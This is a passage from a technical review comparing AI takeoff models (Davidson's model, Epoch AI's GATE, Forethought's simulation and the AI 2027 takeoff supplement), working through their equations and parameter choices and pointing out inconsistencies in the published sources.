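The mechanism described above accounts for much of this speed. In the best-guess scenario, takeoff takes about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 years with it. Davidson reproduces the difference with a toy model in which the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the distance left to full automation. If the whole distance is 1 and the unaided speed is 1, the last 80% takes 0.8 years without automation and 0.8²/2, or 0.32, years with it, which is 2.5 times as fast.

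Software progress in the simulations also accelerates late. In the median case, software doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, every 2.4 years when it is five years away, and every 1.2 years when it is two years away. In the final year, the doubling time is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Someone watching only software progress would see little sign of takeoff until the last two or three years.

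Davidson adjusted these results by hand for factors outside the model. Delays in deploying AI and the need to gather data suggested a slower takeoff, while a sudden jump in capability could make it faster. The final median takeoff time was 3 years for tasks in the whole economy and 5 years for tasks in AI research and chip design. The second figure is larger because, in many simulations, AI has already automated most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

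The dates depended heavily on the assumed training requirement. Davidson repeated the analysis with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶. The median date moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating the model's inputs brings its median date for human-level AI forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. But Davidson's best guess for r, the returns to software research, fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. The published default of 1.25 is not directly comparable with the 1.2 estimate, which includes capability gains.

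## GATE: software growth slows as the ceiling nears

Epoch AI's *GATE* gives an explicit formula for how returns worsen near the software ceiling, which Davidson's summary does not. In *GATE*, money is also the only research input, whereas in Davidson's model AI systems take over research tasks.

### The law of motion and the brake

The software equation starts as the Jones law. I is annual spending on software research in dollars, and φ is the difficulty exponent, written β above:

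> g = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

On its own, this law lets software improve forever. The researchers consider that implausible, so they multiply g by a brake, Λ:

> growth rate of S = g · Λ(S)
>
> Λ(S) = (log Smax − log S) / (log Smax − log S(0))

Smax is the ceiling, and Λ is the share of the orders of magnitude between the starting value of S and the ceiling that remains. Λ falls from 1 at the start of 2025, when S is 1, to 0 at the ceiling. With the default ceiling of 10⁴, each order of magnitude of progress lowers Λ by 0.25. Hardware efficiency follows equations of the same form.

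Although φ itself is constant, the brake affects growth in the same way as a difficulty exponent that keeps rising:

> effective difficulty exponent = φ + 1/ln(Smax/S)

With the default φ of 0.32, this exponent is 0.43 at the start, 0.54 when S is 100 and 0.75 when S is 1,000.

The brake's shape is an assumption, and it matters as much as the height of the ceiling. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub asked how the results would change if software growth looked exponential but was really logistic (S-shaped). A logistic curve would multiply growth by 1 − S/Smax. With a ceiling of 10⁴, that factor is still 0.99 at S = 100, where GATE's brake has already halved growth. GATE's software growth therefore starts to slow on the first day of the simulation, while logistic growth would slow mainly in the last order of magnitude before the ceiling. The researchers give no evidence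 for one shape over the other.

### Where the exponents come from

The default λ of 0.14 is the product of 0.4, roughly the value that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, and 0.35, which adjusts for how extra spending raises the price of research. With this λ, doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%.

The default φ is 0.32, which is 0.4 divided by 1.25, Epoch AI's estimate of the returns to software research. Epoch starts growth at 70% a year to match a doubling time of about 16 months. Like Davidson's estimate, this is deliberately slower than most measurements on individual benchmarks. Epoch then sets θ to 0.0307, which produces 70% growth from $5 billion of annual spending.

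### What happens when software is 100 times as efficient

The table below applies these defaults to a case where spending stays at $5 billion a year. The figures are calculated from the published equations rather than taken from a run of the full model, in which spending changes over time.

| Software efficiency, S | Growth with rising difficulty only | Brake, Λ | Growth with the brake | Spending needed to restore 70% growth |
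|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 70% | $5 billion |
| 10 | 34% | 0.75 | 25% | 1,500 times as much |
| 100 | 16% | 0.5 | 8% | 5.3 million times as much |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.25 | 2% | 140 billion times as much |
| 10,000 | 4% | 0 | 0% | No amount is enough |

When S is 100, rising difficulty multiplies growth by 100^(−0.32), or 0.23, cutting it from 70% to 16%. The brake then halves it to 8%. To restore 70% growth, I^0.14 would have to rise 8.7-fold, so spending would have to rise by a factor of 8.7^(1/0.14), or about 5.3 million, to $26 quadrillion a year. That is roughly 240 times the world's current economic output.

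Rising difficulty alone would require about 37,000 times the original spending, and the brake multiplies that by another 141. Both numbers are this large because λ is low. Even if the world spent its entire output of $110 trillion on software research when S was 100, software would grow by only about 33% a year.

### Conflicting numbers in the paper and documentation

Anyone who wants to reproduce these results has to choose between conflicting inputs, because the paper contradicts itself in three places:

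- **The ceiling** is 10⁴ in the table of software parameters and 10⁵ in the text that explains it. Epoch AI's online documentation also gives 10⁴.
- **Initial research spending** is $5 billion in the table and $10 billion in the heading of the explanation. The explanation itself multiplies 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each, which gives $5 billion, and the calculation of θ uses that figure too.
- **The row for λ** gives a range of 0.14 to 1 and a default of 0.0625, which is outside the range. The two lower numbers have almost certainly changed places. The matching row for hardware has a range of 0.0625 to 1 and a default of 0.14, and the text uses 0.14 for software.

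The paper and the documentation also give different values for φ, and this difference has larger consequences. In the documentation, Epoch AI lists a λ of 0.14 and a ratio λ/φ of 1.25, which imply a φ of about 0.11. With the paper's φ of 0.32, the same λ gives a ratio of only 0.44. The paper's φ makes sense if 1.25 describes the returns to researchers' work and the price adjustment then lowers the returns to each dollar. In the documentation, however, 1.25 describes the returns to spending itself.

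The next table shows how much each choice matters when S is 100. Each row changes one default and, if needed, resets θ to keep initial growth at 70%.

| Assumption | Growth at fixed spending | Spending needed to restore 70% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's defaults | 8% | 5.3 million times as much |
| Ceiling of 10⁵ | 10% | 1.4 million times as much |
| Ceiling of 10¹² | 13% | 137,000 times as much |
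| λ of 0.0625 | 8% | About 10¹⁵ times as much |
| φ of 0.11, as the documentation implies | 21% | 5,600 times as much |

The documentation's φ lowers the required spending almost a thousandfold, to about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI counts the returns to software research among the parameters that most affect the model's results, so users should check which φ their simulation uses.

For clarity, the paper's summary of the update rules leaves out the term that slows software growth near the ceiling, so a reader who copies the software equation from there will get growth without a limit. The initial growth rate of 70% is also ambiguous. Epoch AI intends it to compound once a year, which doubles software in about 16 months, but in the equation it is a continuous rate, which would double software in 12. Epoch's researchers solve the model in one-year steps, so the code may well use annual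 compounding.

### Three arguments for the ceiling

Epoch's researchers call the ceiling highly speculative and offer three rough arguments for it.

The first estimates the least computation that could train an image classifier. A theoretical result by Bubeck and Sellke implies that fitting data smoothly takes at least as many parameters as the number of examples times the number of dimensions in which the data vary. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the researchers use 1,000 classes and 40 dimensions, which gives 40,000 parameters. They assume 400 pieces of data for each of 1,000 images. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so the total is roughly 10¹¹ operations. Training a leading image classifier took 4 × 10²¹ operations, so the possible reduction is about ten orders of magnitude.

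This calculation assumes one image per class, but ImageNet has more than a million images. With a million examples, the same formula gives a minimum of about 10¹⁷ operations, a reduction of less than five orders of magnitude. The argument is therefore compatible with any ceiling from the default to a million times higher.

The second argument, from Davidson, compares AI with the human brain. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life. If training human-level AI takes 10³⁶ operations with current algorithms, matching the brain's efficiency would save 12 orders of magnitude. But the training requirement is very uncertain, and with the 10³¹ operations that Davidson also tested, the saving would be seven orders of magnitude. Epoch AI notes in the documentation that the brain may not be the limit on efficiency.

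The third argument extrapolates from algorithms for language and vision, which have improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four orders of magnitude since 2014. The researchers put the chance of at least four more at over 50%, so by their own reasoning four is a cautious central estimate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the default ceiling of 10⁴ "far too low" and point to the 10¹² in Davidson's model. They give no estimate of their own, but the GATE paper partly supports them, since two of its three arguments suggest ceilings of 10¹⁰ and 10¹², both above the paper's range of 50 to 10⁸. In the documentation, Epoch AI widens the range to 100–10¹² but keeps the default at 10⁴. One defence of the lower number is that the paper defines the ceiling as the limit of the current deep learning paradigm, so a new kind of algorithm could exceed it.

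The choice of ceiling has only a modest effect early on. When S is 100, raising the ceiling from 10⁴ to 10¹² increases growth from 8% to 13%. The ceiling matters much more on the way to full automation. By default, AI can do every task once its effective training compute reaches 10^36.5 operations, and extra computation while the AI runs can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of that. The largest training run therefore has to grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude, from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 10³⁴ effective operations. Under the default ceiling, software can supply at most four of these orders of magnitude, so more than half must come from better chips, more chips and longer training. With a ceiling of 10¹², software could in principle supply them all.

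### How better AI reaches research

In GATE, an imaginary social planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research to maximise people's long-run welfare from consumption. Better software increases effective compute, which allows AI to do more tasks and raises economic output, so the planner can spend more on research. Better software contributes to further software improvement only through this extra spending. According to a footnote, this version does not model the automation of research by AI.

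Economic growth only weakly offsets the slowdown in software growth. If the economy grew tenfold and software research kept its share, research spending would also rise tenfold, but software growth would be only 38% faster. A tenfold increase in S over the same period would cut software growth by 64%, so the combined effect would be to halve it.

GATE measures research input by spending, partly to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. It argues that spending becomes a better measure of research as AI replaces people, because money can pay for either. But a dollar's value to research would then change. In GATE's equations, a dollar of computing buys 100 times as much effective compute when S is 100 as when S is 1, and so could run far more AI researchers, but the research equation gives that dollar no more effect. The price adjustment of 0.35 also reflects the scarcity of human experts,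 which would matter less if companies could run more copies of an AI researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland object to this choice for a similar reason. They prefer Davidson's design, in which more efficient software contributes directly to further research. They say GATE's design leads to a less aggressive takeoff but somewhat earlier AI milestones.

Their two objections depend on each other. Suppose AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research input rose in proportion to S, and λ returned to 0.4 because no price adjustment was needed. Growth would then be proportional to S^0.08 multiplied by the brake. With a ceiling of 10⁴, the brake would outweigh the feedback and growth would slow from the start. With a ceiling of 10¹², growth would speed up until S had risen by about 6.6 orders of magnitude, peaking at about 1.5 times its initial rate. Adding direct feedback to GATE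 would therefore make progress accelerate only if the ceiling were also raised. This calculation starts after AI has taken over the research, so it leaves out the jump in research input at that point.

The planner also invests more than companies probably would, because it values benefits that spill over to others. An optional add-on corrects for this by dividing research spending by a number, ξ, when the planner judges its effects. The printed formula for the marginal return omits a factor of 1/ξ, so a ξ of 5 would make research look about four times as rewarding instead of less rewarding, as intended.

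### Broad automation versus automated research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and Matthew Barnett, another core contributor, give three arguments for the thinking behind this design.

They start with past economic growth. Private research added about 0.2 percentage points to annual US productivity growth from 1988 to 2022, and they credit public research with a similar amount. Output per unit of labour grew by 1.9% a year, so research explains only about a fifth of that growth. Additional capital explains about half. A given percentage increase in labour raises output roughly five times as much as the same increase in research. They conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work.

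Erdil and Barnett's second argument is that AI research needs data from experiments, which require computing power, as well as researchers' effort. If effort were the only input, they would consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not. Of the fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They say a similar value in AI research would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient. They know of no good estimate for AI research and concede that it could be an exception.

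Finally, they argue that AI will automate many other jobs before research. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve laboratory equipment, coordination with colleagues or long projects. An AI that could handle all of these could also do most ordinary jobs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's economic value may eventually come from outside research, but reply that automated research could still produce large capability gains quickly. They think the returns will probably stay well above 1, even after allowing for experiments. They agree that research takes broad abilities, but expect companies to automate it early because the incentives are strong, data is plentiful, and the work is mainly cognitive. Coding was already among the jobs most exposed to AI when they wrote in 2025.

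The first of Erdil and Barnett's arguments has little bearing on GATE's software equation. Research could account for a small share of economic growth and still determine how fast AI improves, and GATE itself attributes all software progress to research. The example of medical scientists is also a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Only the argument about experiments is relevant, but it supports including a direct feedback loop that runs into bottlenecks, not leaving the loop out as GATE does.

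### How far to trust the results

Epoch AI presents GATE's output as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying general patterns and warns that the numerical search for the planner's best choices can fail. Users can check a surprising result by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether the outcome changes a lot.

Some results are unrealistic even with the default settings. The launch announcement for *GATE* acknowledges that the planner in the standard simulation immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Early spending on software research may therefore be far above the $5 billion that the researchers used to set θ.

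The model also treats every advance in algorithms as a gain in effective compute. It counts a technique that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability the same way as one that makes a new ability possible, although only the second may let AI do research it could not do before. Because shortages of training data do not slow progress in the model, its automation dates could be too early.

Epoch AI expects GATE's predictions to be poor near and after full automation. Training is valuable in the model mainly because it lets AI do more tasks, so once AI can do all of them, the planner stops using computing power for training.

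## Forethought's model: the returns parameter falls to zero at the limit

GATE's predictions become unreliable around full automation, which is where Forethought's simulation begins. Davidson and Houlden start it when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They assume that people no longer delay the work, for example by pausing for safety checks on new systems, and that the company's computing power stays fixed. Their model slows software growth by lowering r itself, whereas GATE uses a separate mechanism.

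### The two rules

The model is a version of the Jones law in which research input combines AI labour and experiment compute with an elasticity of substitution of 1. AI labour is proportional to software efficiency S, and experiment compute is constant. The share of progress that comes from labour, α, is set to 0.5. Multiplying α by the parallel exponent λ gives p, which measures how much the pace of progress rises when AI labour doubles. The median p is 0.3 (λ = 0.6 times α = 0.5), although Forethought knows of no good evidence for this value of λ.

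The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(p−β), so each doubling of S multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β−p). Forethought defines r as p/β. Replacing β with p/r gives the first rule:

> next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The threshold is still r = 1, and p affects only how quickly doubling times change.

The second rule lowers r by the same amount after every doubling:

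> next r = current r − starting r / number of doublings from the start to the ceiling

The returns parameter, r, is half its starting value after half the doublings to the ceiling. It reaches zero at the ceiling, where progress stops. Doubling times become extremely long well before that point because the first rule contains 1/r.

The simulation also needs a length for the first doubling. Forethought halves its six-month doubling time for training efficiency to three months, because the model measures software in equivalent copies of an AI. At the median estimate, full automation makes research 8 times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days.

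### How many doublings fit below the ceiling

Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 years of AI progress away, with a median of 11 years, at the recent combined pace of hardware and software improvement. In a footnote, it converts years into doublings at four doublings of effective compute a year, which suggests 44 doublings for the median case.

The simulation uses twice that number because each doubling of effective training compute counts as two doublings of software in the model's unit. The median distance is therefore 88 doublings, and the full range is 48 to 128.

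The published results support this reading. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so it counts ten years of total progress as 20 years of software progress, or 80 doublings. If each year of distance to the ceiling counted as four doublings, even a ceiling 16 years away would allow only 64, and no simulation could reach ten years of total progress, but 18% of simulations do so within one year.

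A smaller mismatch comes from converting units. Forethought estimates the distance to the limit in orders of magnitude and treats each one as a year of progress, or four doublings, but a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings. Eleven orders of magnitude of training efficiency would come to about 73 doublings of software, so the simulation has about 20% more room for progress than the underlying estimate supports.

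### The median case and a case with higher returns

The table shows the two rules applied to a ceiling 88 doublings away, with p at 0.3 and an initial speed-up of 8. In the first case r starts at the median of 1.2, and in the second it starts at 2.4.

| Doublings completed | r, starting at 1.2 | Next doubling takes | Time since start | r, starting at 2.4 | Next doubling takes | Time since start |
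|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 | 2.40 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 144 days | 1.99 | 2.1 days | 85 days |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 224 days | 1.75 | 21 hours | 98 days |
| 44 | 0.60 | 43 days | 1.6 years | 1.20 | 5.5 hours | 107 days |
| 60 | 0.38 | 3.8 years | 13.6 years | 0.76 | 5.9 hours | 111 days |

In the median case, the second doubling is 3% shorter than the first. The returns parameter r falls to 1 after about 15 doublings, one sixth of the way to the ceiling, and by then the pace of progress has risen by only a third. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Software doubles 24 times, equivalent to three years of total progress, in a little over seven months, and the first full year brings about 4.4 years of progress.

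In this case, software does not get near its ceiling in a useful amount of time. After 60 of the 88 doublings, the next one takes almost four years. The height of the ceiling matters mainly because it determines how quickly r falls.

With a starting r of 2.4, most of the speed-up comes from feedback. Progress keeps accelerating for 51 doublings, seven twelfths of the way to the ceiling, and the shortest doubling takes less than five hours. Software makes ten years' worth of progress in under six months. Doublings that short would be impossible if each new AI took weeks to train, so Forethought also tested a version of the model that includes training time.

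For a sense of scale, Forethought notes that the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 came three years after that. It also cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress (a million-fold increase in effective compute) might provide 1,000 times as many AI copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable.

### Where the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude come from

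Forethought estimates the ceiling from two gaps in training efficiency. The first is between human learning and the AI that automates research. Davidson's earlier brain comparison assumed that 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and training the AI takes 10³⁶, which makes human learning 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought uses the same figure for human learning. If training the AI takes 10²⁸ operations, the gap is four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six.

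The second gap is between human learning and the best possible learning. The next table lists its seven components.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000 times | Calculation from language-model scaling |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Share of the day people spend on focused learning |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times | Guess |
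| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guess |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times | Rough calculation from computation and IQ |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

Forethought bases the largest item on DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study, which found that language models train most efficiently on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. Under the same scaling law, a model with far fewer parameters and much more data could match the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Forethought cautions that brains may follow a different law.

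Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Half of those 14 come from the four items that are guesses. Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the first gap of 2 to 6 then gives the range of 6 to 16. Without the cut, the range would be 6 to 20 and its midpoint would rise from 11 to 13.

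The range describes how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. Forethought thinks there is much less room to cut the computation needed for a given ability, since nobody could train human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to output a single token.

In the comments on Forethought's LessWrong post, one reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that he got the figures by asking various people how large each gain might be, and conceded that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation assumed. A wider range would give more weight to very large explosions.

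Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that the high ends added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 in the original text. Davidson corrected the sum but left the cut-off at ten, then reran the model with 16 as the upper limit for the second gap. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from roughly zero to about 10%.

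Past gains in training efficiency are only a rough check on how distant the limit is. The largest gain Forethought cites from Epoch's research is two orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Finnveden objected that this measures savings at a fixed level of ability, where there is less room for improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakens the case against a distant limit, and he knew of no data on gains in ability from a fixed amount of compute.

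### What the simulations found

Forethought ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of total progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The other inputs are log-uniform, so a speed-up of 2 to 4 times is as likely as one of 16 to 32 times.

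Most of Forethought's estimates of the initial speed-up are above its median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. A simple economic model gave 15, because having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold and having each think 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

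The simulation draws r and p independently, although both depend on λ and α. Davidson and Houlden defend this choice because their best evidence is about r, the ratio of output growth to input growth. If p is high, β must also be high to match that evidence.

The next table gives the results for the main model and two variants.

| Outcome | Main model | With retraining | With a gradual boost |
|---|---|---|---|
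| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Forethought advises readers to trust at most one significant figure, so it reports its main results as about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year.

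In the comments on Forethought's post, Finnveden worked out which inputs produce these results. If r stays at 1, achieving three years of progress in one year requires an initial speed-up of at least 6, because software must also make up for the missing growth in hardware. The median speed-up and the median r are both slightly above the values needed, so the outcome is slightly more likely than not. The decline in r lowers this probability by only 5 to 10%.

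Fitting ten years of progress into one year is harder, because r has to stay high for longer and the ceiling has to be at least ten years of progress away. The probability is about 20% if r declines gradually and 33% if r stays constant until software reaches the ceiling. Finnveden found that it rises to about 60% without a ceiling, which is roughly the chance that r starts above 1. It is also about 60% with a ceiling if r starts at 3.6, which is roughly the chance that the ceiling is far enough away.

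Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. The last conclusion follows directly from an input, because no simulated ceiling is more than 16 years of progress away, so no run can produce 30 years, however high r is.

### Retraining and the approach to full automation

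The main model lets software progress speed up without limit, even though companies must train each new generation of AI. In the retraining variant, training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and developers use one doubling of software efficiency to achieve that. If doubling the pace would otherwise have taken five doublings of efficiency, it now takes six. This changes the exponent in the first rule from x = p(1/r − 1) to x/(1 + |x|). The printed formula has λ where it should have p.

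Retraining barely changes the results, though it may slightly raise the chance of ten years of progress in one year. The difference is small enough to be random variation, but it may also follow from the formula. When r is 2.4, retraining changes x only from −0.175 to −0.149, so progress accelerates slightly less. When r has fallen to 0.2, x drops from 1.2 to 0.55, so progress slows much less near the ceiling. Forethought justifies this on the grounds that developers have time for longer training runs once progress has slowed.

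The gradual-boost variant starts with today's AI, which speeds up software progress by 10%. The boost grows to its full value over five years, while computing power increases about 4,000-fold. Forethought raises the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling to 14 years, since software has more room to improve at this earlier date.

This variant nearly doubles the chance of ten years of progress in one year, which puzzled a commenter who expected early automation to use up the easy improvements. Davidson replied that the new inputs explain the increase and that the gradual approach would produce a slower takeoff with the original inputs. Some of the increase comes from assuming higher returns rather than from modelling the years before full automation, because an r that starts at 1.7 is still about 1.3 at the point where the main model begins, compared with 1.2 in the main model.

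### If computing power keeps growing

Davidson and Houlden call the assumption of fixed compute conservative. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate, it would directly add about half a year of progress per year. It would also speed up research, and Davidson guessed in the comments that the total gain would be about one year of progress per year.

Growing compute matters most when r is below 1, as it is at the start of about 42% of the simulations, because progress on a fixed stock of chips then fades after the initial jump. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson considers the case where computing power instead grows at a constant exponential rate. Companies can run more and better AI researchers each year, and the feedback from better software multiplies the resulting growth by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8.

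Using quick best-guess inputs, Davidson estimates that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast as today and total progress 2.1 times as fast, without a software intelligence explosion. The formula treats the returns parameter, r, as constant. If r declines as software approaches its ceiling, the speed-up shrinks, and when r reaches zero the feedback adds nothing.

### AI ability measured as extra copies

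The model treats labour as proportional to software, so it counts every gain in ability as an equivalent number of extra copies. One commenter objected that a superintelligent researcher might make discoveries in a month that no number of human-level researchers could match. Davidson agreed that greater ability would probably drive most of the progress. He explained that the model estimates what a small gain in ability is worth today and assumes that later gains of the same size are worth just as much. It also assumes that extra copies never stop being useful, which would be unrealistic for literal copies. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel.

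As a check, Davidson calculated that the model's median inputs imply researchers become about four times as productive with every tenfold increase in effective training compute. A separate estimate, based on a survey of AI company staff and Greenblatt's work, gave a factor of 2.2. Davidson took this as a sign that the model may overweight ability, although the second estimate leaves out some of the possible gain.

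Forethought counts better training data as software, but much recent progress came from text that already existed on the internet. AI researchers would have to create new data themselves, for example by building virtual environments for AI to practise in. Davidson said that not thinking this through was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but suggested that purpose-made data might teach AI useful skills better than the internet does.

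### If r does not fall in a straight line

Davidson and Houlden say that the straight-line decline "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen while software is still far below its limit, if further gains require experiments too large for the available chips. They might also stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of that limit.

The table below shows total progress in the first year under three versions of the rule, with the other inputs at their medians. In the last row, r falls at twice the straight-line rate and reaches zero halfway to the original ceiling.

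| Path of r | Starting r of 1.2 | Starting r of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant until the ceiling | 11 years | 11 years |
| Straight line | 4.4 years | 10.3 years |
| Twice as fast | 3.3 years | 5.4 years |

In the median case, the forecast changes far more if r falls late than if it falls early. If r stays at 1.2, software completes all 88 doublings in about 319 days, whereas doubling the rate of decline removes only about a year of progress. If r starts at 2.4, software already gets most of the way to the ceiling under the straight-line rule, so a late fall adds little and an early fall cuts progress almost in half.

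Davidson himself doubted that r would fall as slowly at first as the model assumes. In reply to Finnveden, he gave the example of an r of 4 with the ceiling 15 orders of magnitude away. The straight-line rule would keep r above 1 for more than 11 of them, but Davidson saw a good chance that it would drop below 1 after only a few, which would make the model too aggressive in predicting ten years of progress in one. One reason he gave for an early drop was that AI labour would multiply while computing power grew much more slowly. The fall in r would then come from a shortage of chips rather than from software nearing its limit, and buying more chips could raise r again. The model cannot represent such a recovery because its r depends only on how many doublings software has completed.

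## AI 2027: research speed multipliers assigned to capability milestones

Forethought's simulation needs a starting value of r and a rule for how r falls. The takeoff supplement to AI 2027, from April 2025, instead starts by estimating how long human researchers would take to reach the next level of AI capability without help from AI. As Forethought observes, this makes the forecast less dependent on estimates of the returns to software research. The forecast still implies a value of r for each stage of takeoff, but readers have to work out most of these values from other numbers.

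### Dividing human years by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that the leading company's computing power stays fixed from then on. They define four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding work in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder. The company can run 30 of these agents for every human researcher on 5% of its computing power.
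- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at every part of AI research, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the company's median researcher. The gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so if the best human is 3 times as good as the median, this AI is 9 times as good as the best human.
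- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

For each step, they estimate how many years today's human workforce would need, then divide by the progress multiplier. The multiplier rises during the step, and the simulation interpolates it exponentially. If it grows by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human research completed, the time needed is:

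> calendar time = human-only time × (1/start − 1/end) / ln(end/start)

Here "start" and "end" are the multipliers at the two milestones. For the second step, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.30 years. The formula closely reproduces the published medians:

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
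| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The first published median is lower than the formula's result because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Humans alone would need more than a century for all three steps. With AI doing the research, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, though the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

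AI 2027 accounts for diminishing returns by having each step between capability milestones take humans about five times as long as the one before. The steps still get shorter in calendar time because the research speed multiplier grows faster than the human time required.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains that simple division is legitimate here because the multiplier compares AI with humans working on the same problem at the same stage, so both face the same shortage of easy discoveries. However, the team's separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive assumed that AI that doubles research speed would also double software growth indefinitely. Lifland says this was wrong because it ignored diminishing returns.

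### How long would humans need?

The four-year estimate for the first step is based on three possible obstacles. The AI may only need new training environments that teach research skills, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think would take humans about two years to build. Those environments may require much more computing power than the company has, in which case researchers must first find more efficient algorithms. Or the missing skills may require a scientific advance. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow about five years for either of the last two obstacles. Their main precedent is the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero, which they say took about a decade but actually took about six years.

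They calculate the second step from an assumed law of diminishing returns. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the value of AI labour by the same amount. They guess that the field will have accumulated about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI first matches the company's median researcher. Humans would then need another 5 years to reach a superhuman researcher, which raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so it requires multiplying the total by 1.5 twice:

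> 15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

This is the published estimate of 19 years. Its 80% interval, 2.3 to 380 years, comes almost entirely from uncertainty in the 5-year guess, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an interval of 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 years for a guess of 1 year and 394 for a guess of 25.

For the last step, AI 2027 estimates that the gap to superintelligence is 1.5 times as large as the previous gap. The same formula then gives about 80 years. The published median is 95 years because the simulation draws the size of the gap from a wide range, 0.3 to 7.5 times the previous one. The resulting interval extends to a million years, which AI 2027 considers probably too high.

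Lifland calls the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. They assume a company that has a superhuman coder and refuses to use it, which nobody will observe. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a median of 11.5 human-only years for the second step, well below AI 2027's 19, but expected it to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. Their answers imply an average multiplier of about 12 during this step, compared with about 64 in AI 2027, so they were much more sceptical about the speed-up than about the difficulty of the research.

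### From 5 to 25

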